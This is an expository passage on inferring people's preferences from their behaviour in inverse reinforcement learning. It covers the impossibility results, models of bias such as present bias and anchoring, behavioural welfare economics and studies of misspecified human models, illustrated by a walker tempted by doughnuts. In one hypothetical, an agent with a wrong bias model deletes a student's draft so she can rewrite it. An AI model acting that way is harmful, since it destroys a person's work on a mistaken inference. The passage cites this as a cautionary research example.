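To tell apart the parameter values along a ridge, the agent needs to observe a different kind of choice. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for reversals of preference, and for people who pay to restrict their own future options. The agent could ask the walker to order lunch the evening before. Both meals are then in the future, so she compares 4β with βC, and β cancels out. The agent can measure C by finding out how much better the doughnut order has to be before she switches to it, and can then infer β from her behaviour at the door.

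## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Asking the walker to order lunch the evening before lets the agent measure her utilities separately from her present bias, but only if a meal is worth the same to her in the evening as at the shop door. If she enjoys doughnuts more when she can smell them, she will order the café meal in the evening and buy a doughnut in the morning without making a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that the problem is general, because if an observer assumes nothing about how a person plans, that person's behaviour is no evidence of what they want.

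### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage. It knows how the world works and knows the person's policy π for every possible situation. It can already predict her perfectly, so watching her for longer adds nothing. It only has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if

p(R) = π

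Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner makes the two compatible. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, and the same holds for every other reward function.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling all of someone's utilities changes neither her choices nor her ranking of the options. If several rankings fit what a rational person does on one street, an observer can watch her on other streets to narrow them down. Watching more streets does not separate a bias from a preference, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the person's policy for every street.

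Here are three explanations of a walker who goes in at the shop door every morning. The utilities are totals for each meal.

| Explanation | Doughnut | Café | Lunch she would be better off with |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes doughnuts and plans rationally | 9 | 4 | Doughnut |
| She likes the café and is tempted (present bias of 0.5) | 4 | 9 | Café |
| She hates doughnuts and seeks what she hates | −9 | −4 | Café |

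All three explanations predict the same behaviour every morning. So does a version of the second that reverses the sign of every utility and has her pursue the opposite of what she wants, but this version implies that she would be better off with the doughnut.

An agent that must act despite this uncertainty can't protect the walker from a bad outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. If the reward function is unknown, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Suppose each lunch is worth between −1 and 1 to the walker. If the agent always brings the same lunch, the regret may be 2. If it tosses a coin to choose the lunch, the expected regret is at most 1, and no other method has a lower worst-case expected regret.

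*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves something similar about long records of a person's life. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record but call for different actions. If the agent chooses the right action for the first world with probability q, it chooses the right action for the second with probability at most 1 − q. It is therefore wrong half the time or more in at least one of them, and a longer record of the same kind doesn't change this.

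### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its reward function looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit the behaviour perfectly but contain no useful information about what the person wants.

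| Planner | Reward function | The walker at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and goes in |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Wants to go in because that is what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything except go in, and goes in |

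Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a program of 10,000 bits. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces the person's policy, so a program for the indifferent planner can reuse those 10,000 bits and add an instruction to return that policy whatever the reward. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the whole program is at most 10,050 bits. The other two pairs need similarly short additions, so these three pairs are all close to the minimum length, however complicated the person is.

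The same trick reverses any explanation. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits the behaviour equally well, and its program is about as long, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether the walker prefers the café to the doughnut or the reverse.

The degenerate and reversed pairs provably fit the behaviour. The proof that they are nearly as simple as possible, however, assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the additions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written as the single digit 0 and all others are enormously long. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, but in ordinary languages the additions take a few lines.

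Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones. Their first argument is that a sensible explanation must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why anchoring affects the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This is weak by itself, because the policy already contains much of that information. Their second, better argument is that an explanation must also specify whose judgement of mistakes it follows, which the policy does not contain. These judgements differ between cultures and between people, and even one person's can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that nobody has yet found a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes, but this is suggestive at most.

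The conjecture matters because small differences in length can greatly change an explanation's prior probability. If each extra bit halves that probability, 50 bits reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If a sensible explanation were the shortest, it could therefore be far more probable than the degenerate ones. If the conjecture is true, the same arithmetic counts heavily against the sensible explanation. Reversed explanations are a problem either way, since a program that picks the smallest number is as short as one that picks the largest.

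Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains when simplicity depends on running time as well as length. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is always 0, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy pair.

An assistant acts on the reward function alone, so it matters how an explanation of behaviour is divided between biases and preferences. Physics has a similar ambiguity, because one could move all the information in a theory into either the laws or the starting conditions, but physicists can use any division that makes the same predictions.

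*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) draws a different lesson from Occam's razor and proposes dropping underlying preferences altogether. In this theory, people complete patterns from memory, social context and their sense of who they are. Rational choice is one of the scripts they learn, and their preferences are a product of this process. Such a model might predict the walker's behaviour well, but we attribute preferences to people here in order to satisfy them, as Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. An assistant with no account of her preferences could know that she will go into the shop and still have no reason to bring her one lunch rather than the other.

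### More data do not supply a model of mistakes

In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without the theorems. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and using them to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because a real agent has far less data and computing power, but he thought even this problem was still wide open.

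Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. But an agent that copied a perfect model of the walker would buy a doughnut whenever she would. To choose better than she does, it needs a model of her mistakes, so that it knows which parts of her behaviour to leave out. Predictive accuracy can't identify that model, because the predictions are the same whether the doughnut is classed as a lapse or a treat. Christiano also doesn't expect to resolve this by asking what the brain is optimised for. The most likely answer to that question is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

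Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is an example, and the system that learned route preferences from Google Maps trips fits his description. He doubts the same approach can work for designing a city or running a company.

### The rational person inside the biased one

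Economists face a version of this problem even if people never make mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that a person's well-being can depend on options she does not take. Someone may enjoy an apple less when a sweet is beside it, but her choices from each set of options do not reveal which set makes her better off. In their most extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful early death but would be happiest if death were her only option. Nothing she chooses could rule this out, so economists have to rely on common sense to do so.

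Kőszegi and Rabin also show that a sensible assumption can let us infer beliefs from choices. Suppose a coin has come up heads three times in a row. A person now prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. With no earlier flips, she would choose the second bet. If the flips do not affect how much she values money, she must think the run of heads has made tails more likely. If her utility is proportional to money, she gives tails a probability above about 0.54.

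After the same three heads, she prefers a bet that gives 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that gives 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She accepts less fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks more likely, so she must like oranges better than apples. The assumption about money makes it possible to identify both her mistake and her preference. Without it, one could say that she just enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, and none of her choices would prove otherwise.

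Behavioural welfare economics makes such assumptions on a larger scale when it treats choices that violate rational choice theory as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker for doctors who must decide on behalf of an unconscious patient. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier survey answers, then removes the loss aversion and probability weighting. A patient with prospect theory's 1992 parameters refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, because its value to her is −32.5. With a loss aversion of 1 and both weights at 0.5, the value is +2.5, so a doctor using the corrected model would accept the bet for her. If she really minds losing $100 that much, the correction has removed a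 preference.

Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes a rational person inside the biased one, without any psychological account of how that inner person forms consistent preferences. They imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Even if Joe had perfect information, intelligence and self-control, knowing exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake is may not settle which is better overall. He could then keep choosing whichever is more prominent without any error of reasoning, so removing his errors need not uncover a preference.

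Some cases are clear. If energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. Cake and fruit have no such ranking.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach by distinguishing how well someone reasons from how consistent her attitudes are. Economists can look for consistent preferences without imagining an inner person who reasons her way to them. This answers the psychological objection, but consistency alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting preferences to give up, as Savage's answers to Allais illustrate.

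The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a more cautious rule. They set aside choices that a person made when she could not attend to or process information properly, and keep only the rankings that her remaining choices never contradict. The walker orders the café meal in the evening but takes the doughnut at the door, so the rule ranks neither above the other unless one choice is set aside. That should be the choice at the door if the smell clouds her judgement, or the evening order if she cannot imagine then how hungry she will be. Someone has to decide between these views before the rule can rank the two options.

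### Agreement, regret, reflection and self-binding

People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions* that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias rather than a human value. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people share beliefs, called normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these beliefs from observation alone.

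An agent could learn some of these assumptions by asking many people which actions are mistakes. This would settle cases on which nearly everyone agrees, but not cases like Allais's problem, where people disagree. The answers could also depend on whom the agent asks, since Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

What people say is also behaviour. The theorem also allows a planner that makes the walker say "I prefer the café" regardless of what she wants. Her words help the agent infer her preference only if it assumes they are usually sincere and accurate.

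Suppose a woman eats a doughnut and then says she should not have gone into the shop. If stated regret is usually right, the agent can reject the explanation that she likes doughnuts and plans rationally. Regret about the decision itself is better evidence of a mistake than regret about the result, since a good decision can turn out badly. But people also express regret out of politeness, and dieters can feel guilty about ordinary meals. Armstrong concludes that when to believe someone's regret depends on context in a complicated way, and that a rule listing all the contexts would no longer be simple. An agent that treated regret as the only measure of a mistake might try to stop her from regretting things instead of helping her choose well.

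A more direct test is to ask people to reflect on their choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered people six principles of rational choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants could let a principle choose for them, with real money at stake, or choose for themselves. They adopted the principles about 85 per cent of the time, but deliberately unappealing opposites, such as preferring C to A in that example, only about 10 per cent of the time. They then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them where their choices broke a principle they had adopted.

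In 47 per cent of these conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the principle. In 13 per cent they gave up the principle, and in just over a third they left the conflict as it was. If a person's view after reflection is the right one, the original choice was a mistake in nearly half of the conflicts, but this assumption does not settle the ones people left alone. People might also have changed their answers because they like to be consistent, and the choices involved prizes of at most $30.

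Self-binding is harder to fake because the person has to give something up to do it. If the walker pays a friend to keep her away from the shop, she seems to regard going in as a mistake. For the agent to agree, it has to assume that her judgement when she makes the arrangement has more authority than her judgement at the door. She may also be paying to avoid the effort of resisting, even if she would have walked past anyway.

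When people don't restrict their own future choices, it is even harder to tell whether they are making a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin describe two people who would be happier without access to sweets but never give up that access. One wrongly expects that the sweets won't tempt her, while the other finds it unpleasant to admit that she needs the restriction. They make the same choices, but only the first person is making a mistake.

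### Restricting the planner

The agent can instead make assumptions about how people plan. Assuming resource rationality, for example, rules out the possibility that a person systematically seeks what she hates. But the agent must also know which environment people's mental shortcuts suit, which may be the one in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are certain is false.

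Assuming that she is nearly rational, for example by modelling her with a Boltzmann planner, also rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. This assumption works well when errors are close to random, but it leads us to mistake a repeated temptation for a preference. It is demanding even without temptation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option, which people with limited minds do not.

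Neither assumption excludes the greedy pair, because someone who wants to do exactly what she does is perfectly rational and hardly needs to think. The agent also needs to assume something about the reward function, for instance that the walker cares about what she eats and how she feels, not about going through a particular door. Evans and colleagues did this by giving each restaurant one fixed utility, so that a detour could count as evidence of temptation.

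Some researchers start with a near-rational planner and let it adapt to the data, as Rohin Shah and colleagues did in their experiments. Another approach, which *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses, is to learn the link between wants and behaviour from cases where the reward is known. The agent then has to assume that this link still holds where the reward is unknown.

### Anchoring as a test case

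Even anchoring, which seems obviously not to be a preference, can be read as one from behaviour alone. In *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong imagines someone who spins a wheel, sees either £0.01 or £100, and will then pay £1 for a chocolate bar after the low number and £3 after the high one. In a second scenario, she watches a film that reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and will pay £1 without nuts and £3 with them. Most people would call the first difference a bias and the second a matter of taste, but the prices are the same. An observer who had only a record of what she saw and what she paid could explain the first difference by saying that she enjoys paying more after seeing a large number.

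*Three anchorings* adds a case between a clear bias and a clear preference. Armstrong considers a change in the price a customer will pay clearly a bias when it depends on an irrelevant number, clearly a preference when it depends on taste, and debatable when it depends on the seller's attitude. For example, a customer who pays more to a friendly seller may be responding to an irrelevant cue or may be glad to reward friendliness.

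Even an agent that assumes the wheel biases her price cannot yet tell what the chocolate is worth to her. If the price is a weighted average of her own valuation and the number on the wheel, her valuation is £1.02. If the averaging applies to the logarithms of the amounts, it is £1.87. A trial with the wheel at £1 would help distinguish the two models, because the first predicts a price of £1.02 and the second £1.73. With more data, the agent can therefore choose between two models of anchoring, but only after assuming that the wheel distorts a fixed valuation.

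One could try to justify that assumption by looking at the process that produces her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want to win his money and think, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. She would match the bet in either case. If Alice were a computer program, one could read its code to find out whether she was using the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she was trying to win or lose, but only by knowing what the variables stood for. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, and deciding which signal represents a want would take further assumptions.

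### Writing the assumptions down

A modeller cannot avoid normative assumptions but can state each one clearly enough that someone could reject it. The modeller can then repeat the inference with different assumptions and report how the inferred preferences change. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, similarly argue for using an explicit model of how people choose when judging their welfare.

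Suppose the walker always orders the café meal in the evening, goes into the doughnut shop on three mornings out of four, and says afterwards that she regrets it. The report might look like this:

| Assumption | Inferred preference |
|---|---|
| Her only errors are random, and each meal has one fixed value | Doughnut, judging by her mornings |
| Each meal has one fixed value, and she gives too much weight to immediate pleasure | Café |
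| She makes no mistakes, and a meal's value depends on where she chooses it | Doughnut at the door, café when ordering ahead |
| Her stated regret is accurate | Café |
| Only rankings that her choices never contradict count | None |

Ordinary evidence rules out the first row, because someone who preferred doughnuts and made only random errors would usually order them in the evening too. Three of the other four rows support bringing the café meal to her desk when she orders ahead, and the last gives no ranking, so that recommendation depends little on the disputed assumptions.

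Whether she would be better off walking past the shop does depend on them. The second and fourth rows imply that she would, the third implies that she would not, and the last leaves it open. If the agent reports only that she prefers the café, it hides a choice its designer made. Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest description, which they call regularisation. For example, a doctor can adjust a patient's inconsistent answers to fit a workable model without claiming that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along.

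## Learning the biases from data and testing what a wrong model costs

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Every model an agent uses will therefore be partly wrong, and the agent's designer needs to know the consequences of those inaccuracies. The designer can assume that people make only random errors, assume a particular bias, or train a model to learn from data how people plan.

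### The cost of assuming only noise

Researchers cannot directly measure the harm a wrong model does with real people, because they have no independent record of what those people want. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they knew. They generated 20 random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three states could carry a reward, and each reward could take four values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 64 candidates. Any failure therefore came from the observer's model of the person or from uninformative behaviour, not from approximations in the calculation.

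They scored the observer by its log loss, −ln of the probability it gives to the true reward function. An observer that ignores the behaviour and keeps a uniform prior gives that function a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 4.16. An observer that treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could do worse. The choice of model also mattered far more than which bias the person had.

In the example with two doughnut branches, the agent that allowed only for slips got worse at inferring the walker's preference with each morning it watched her. Its log loss on whether she prefers the café rose from 0.69 before any observations to 1.10 after one morning and 1.61 after two.

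The observer did not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many of the simulations, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming noise. Chan and colleagues also simulated a person who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while the observer assumed she discounted the future steeply, and then swapped the two biases. In both cases the observer did better than one that assumed noise.

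### Why a bias can reveal more than rational choice

When the observer had the correct model and 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the person revealed more than a rational person would. Strong optimism was the most revealing. Chan and colleagues explain this by mutual information, the amount by which seeing a person's policy π reduces uncertainty about her reward function θ:

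I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the uncertainty before seeing the policy and H(θ | π) is what remains afterwards. If every candidate reward function leads to the same behaviour, the two are equal and the observer learns nothing.

Suppose an agent watching a walker at the shop door knows that the doughnut is worth 4 in total and wants to find out whether the café is worth 9 or 15. A rational walker passes the shop in both cases. A walker with a present bias of 0.5 values the doughnut at 6 and the café at either 4.5 or 7.5, so she goes in if the café is worth 9 and walks on if it is worth 15. If the agent knows her bias, it can learn the café's value from one choice. If the candidates are 3 and 9, the rational walker's choice distinguishes them, but the biased walker goes in both times. A bias moves the point at which behaviour changes, which helps the agent only when the new point lies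 between the values it wants to tell apart.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into the right-hand lane. Its driver placed one of four possible weights on maintaining speed. The observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity of inferred to true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

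An observer who identified the weight with certainty would gain ln 4, or 1.386. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The gains in the table roughly match what an observer would get if overtaking separated two of the four weights from the other two when the driver planned three steps ahead, and one from the other three when the driver planned five. The last column comes from a second method that produces a single estimate instead of a posterior.

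Random error can be informative too. How often a Boltzmann chooser picks the worse option shows how far apart the options are in value, while perfect choices show only which is better. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But the observer needs a precise model of a bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, though a rough model is often enough to do better than treating the bias as random noise.

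### Learning the planner

Assuming a particular bias is risky because it may be the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because of the planning fallacy. An agent that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again. Shah and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, who warned in 2017 that the wrong model of a person's failings can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

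Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner, using a neural network whose layers imitate rounds of the Bellman equation. They first held the rewards fixed and adjusted the network until it produced the observed behaviour. Then they held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards for new tasks until the predicted behaviour matched what was observed.

Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, so the researchers had to add assumptions. One was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They then either gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, or assumed that the person was close to optimal and first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour. Without this initial training, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

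The experiments simulated 12 people in grids of 14 by 14 squares. Six made no random errors. One of these was optimal, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, one each. The remaining six were the same people with Boltzmann noise. For each group of six, the table shows the average share of the maximum reward that an agent obtained by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

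| Planner assumed by the observer | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned by assuming near-optimality | 87% | 86% |
| Exact equation for a near-optimal person | 96% | 48% |

The learned networks beat the fixed assumptions on average, mainly because they worked reasonably well whether or not the person made random errors. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more than learning the bias gained. The table supports this only for people who make no random errors. For an optimal person, the exact equation obtained 98 per cent and the learned networks about 87. When people made random errors, the exact equation did much worse than either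 learned network, probably because it treated those errors as deliberate.

Real people make random errors, so the 2019 result is a weaker argument against learned planners than its summary suggests. But the network needed thousands of tasks from one person who always planned the same way, and it did best when it had the true rewards for most of those tasks. Later models of search budgets and drivers' attention need less data because the modeller fixes the structure of the planner and learns only a few numbers about each person.

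Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid specifying a planner at all. They use several people who share the same goal but carry it out imperfectly. For each person k, they keep only the reward functions r under which her policy πₖ falls short of the best possible by no more than a stated amount εₖ:

max V_r(π) − V_r(πₖ) ≤ εₖ

Here V_r(π) is the value of policy π under r, and the maximum is over all policies. Each additional person can rule out more reward functions. If people's mistakes differ enough, we can identify the best behaviour from the reward functions that remain, even though nobody has demonstrated it.

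They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one shortcut. With one person, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 when judged by the inferred reward. With 20 people, the gap was 0.043. Under a standard method that explains all the behaviour as noise, the gap stayed at about 0.55. They also trained a small language model to judge arithmetic done with five tools, using five simulated demonstrators who each knew one tool. The noise-based method preferred the correct answer to a flawed one only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The new method averaged 70 per cent.

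The method needs an upper limit on how badly each person does, which an agent seldom knows. The walker loses 5 by her own utilities when she eats the doughnut, so any limit below 5 would rule out her true preference. A limit of 5 or more allows her true preference, but also allows the possibility that she prefers doughnuts. Records of other people with the same tastes could help determine which she prefers only if some of those people didn't give in to the same doughnuts.

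### When a wrong model still finds the best option

The simulations cover particular biases in particular worlds. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in the model are harmless in general. The analysis assumes the observer has unlimited data and picks a reward function that reproduces the person's policy under the observer's model of the planner. The inference succeeds in a weak sense if that reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and in a strong sense if it also ranks all other policies correctly.

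For the Boltzmann model, they prove that the weak kind of success requires only that, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. Her errors may otherwise follow any pattern, because the model can reproduce any such set of frequencies and always gives the highest value to the most frequent action.

If the walker goes in on 40 per cent of mornings, fitting the Boltzmann model correctly shows that she prefers the café. But the estimated difference in utility is only ln(0.6/0.4)/β, which is 0.41 at β = 1, when the true difference is 5. An assistant using this estimate to decide whether the café was worth a detour that lowered her utility by 1 would wrongly advise against it.

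The Boltzmann model succeeds in the strong sense only if its sole error is the value of β, which scales all the inferred utilities together. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no misspecification, which is why Boltzmann rationality proved comparatively robust. The Boltzmann model's condition still fails, however, when a person gives in to a temptation on most mornings.

### When a small error matters

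Neither kind of success is guaranteed if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how bad the result can be, using a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. They prove that, in almost any environment, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of about 0.5.

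For example, a person can go straight to something worth 5 or take a two-step detour that is worth nothing to her. She discounts by a factor of 0.90 per step and goes straight. An observer that assumes a factor of 0.89 can explain this with a reward of −890 for the first step of the detour and 1,000 for the second, because −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0. At her real discount factor, those rewards would make the detour worth 10, so the observer has inferred a reward function under which she should have taken the detour.

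A mistake about the environment can do the same. Suppose an observer thinks the floor is slippery, so that a person who steps right moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves then has the same average as −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal, so the observer cannot tell from her steps which reward function she has. If the floor is in fact dry and every step goes straight, the second reward function penalizes stepping right, and an observer that acts on it will avoid the direction she wants to go.

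These are worst cases. The detour example needs two enormous rewards that almost cancel, which most observers would consider implausible. If no single reward can be larger than 10, the same error in the discount factor changes the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions could remove some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function.

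Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also find that a tiny bias can cause a huge error, but only by constructing a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under an extra condition, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between the true and assumed policies

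where the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward.

The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further does not make the action more likely again. The hyperbolic walker with k = 1 can break this rule if she is sophisticated and a side street avoids the shop but is one step longer. If the doughnut's pleasure on arrival is below 4.5, it does not tempt her and she takes the main street. Between 4.5 and about 7.9, she takes the side street to avoid the doughnut. Above that, she takes the main street again because she is content to have it. The guarantee therefore fails for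 someone who plans around her own temptation.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by squared distance, since two reward functions with tiny values can be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues, however, report that small errors in the human model caused only small errors in the inferred reward, both in simulations and in tests with human data. Their result is a reason to keep improving models of people, but it does not guarantee that any particular model will lead to an accurate reward.

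### Fitting the amount of noise

A designer who keeps the Boltzmann model still has to choose β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues compare the common default of 1 with a value fitted to the person. They fit β by giving the person a known goal, observing the resulting behaviour, and choosing the value that makes that behaviour most likely. They then use that β to infer other goals.

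When simulated people made only random errors, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. When they were biased, fitting helped with those who were short-sighted or cared only about the peak of an experience, but not with optimists. The best β for an optimist varied with her goal, so a value fitted to one goal did not transfer to another. Even where fitting helped, the observer often did much worse than one that knew the true bias.

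Overestimating β is especially harmful. Suppose the café is really worth 5 more than the doughnut, and the walker goes into the doughnut shop once. The table compares the true explanation with the opposite one, that the doughnut is worth 5 more.

| Assumed β | Chance of going in if she prefers the café | Odds against the truth after one visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 148 to 1 |
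| 2 | 0.005% | 22,000 to 1 |

An observer that sets β too high treats a single lapse as near proof of what the person wants. If it sets β too low, it learns slowly from good choices but can still reach the right answer, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. However, an agent that chooses what to ask may avoid asking people to compare options if it thinks they do so carelessly, even where their comparisons are reliable.

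They also tested seven people, who each demonstrated routes through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference to inference from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the agent could choose which kind of question to ask. Seven people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

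These results need not contradict the proof that a wrong β does not harm the ranking, because the proof assumes unlimited data and an observer that is free to rescale all the utilities to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues used five pieces of feedback at a time and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards. With so little data, β determines how far one mistake moves the posterior. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the observer that assumed noise used a β of 10, so part of its poor performance may have come from overconfidence.

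The findings on small errors appear to conflict for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues averaged over random worlds with 64 modest candidate reward functions and found that an approximate model of the bias is often good enough, while Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function and looked for the worst one.

Fitting β does not make temptation a random error, but it can limit the damage from modelling it as one. If the walker goes in three mornings out of four although the café is known to be better for her, the best-fitting β is 0. The agent then treats her choices as noise and keeps its prior, which is better than inferring the wrong preference.

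### Checks before relying on a model

The first check is to simulate people whose biases differ from those the model assumes and see whether the model recovers the rewards the modeller gave them. Suppose two walkers both value the doughnut at 4 and the café at 9 and make Boltzmann errors with a β of 0.5. One has a present bias of 0.5 and goes in for the doughnut on 68 per cent of mornings. The other has no bias and goes in on 8 per cent. The agent knows the doughnut's utilities and the amount of noise, and observes enough mornings to learn these frequencies exactly. The table shows the value it infers for the café.

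| Assumed model | Tempted walker | Merely noisy walker |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.5 | 9 |
| Noise and a present bias of 0.6 | 6.8 | 17.7 |
| Noise and a present bias of 0.5 | 9 | 22 |
| Noise and a present bias of 0.4 | 12.3 | 28.5 |

If the agent assumes only noise, it ranks the tempted walker's meals in the wrong order. If it assumes a present bias, it gets the order right at all three strengths of bias, although its estimate of the café's value varies by a factor of almost two. If it assumes a temptation that the other walker does not have, it ranks her meals correctly but estimates the café's value at roughly two to three times the real value, so it might send her on long detours to get there.

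Varying the parameters in this way shows which conclusions depend on them. Here the agent could recommend the café to the tempted walker without knowing her exact bias, but it should not use the inferred value to decide how much inconvenience the café is worth.

Another check is to predict behaviour in situations the model has not seen, chosen so that the competing explanations give different predictions. The noise-only model perfectly reproduces the tempted walker's morning choices at the door. When she orders lunch the evening before, it predicts that she will choose the doughnut 68 per cent of the time, but she chooses it only 22 per cent of the time.

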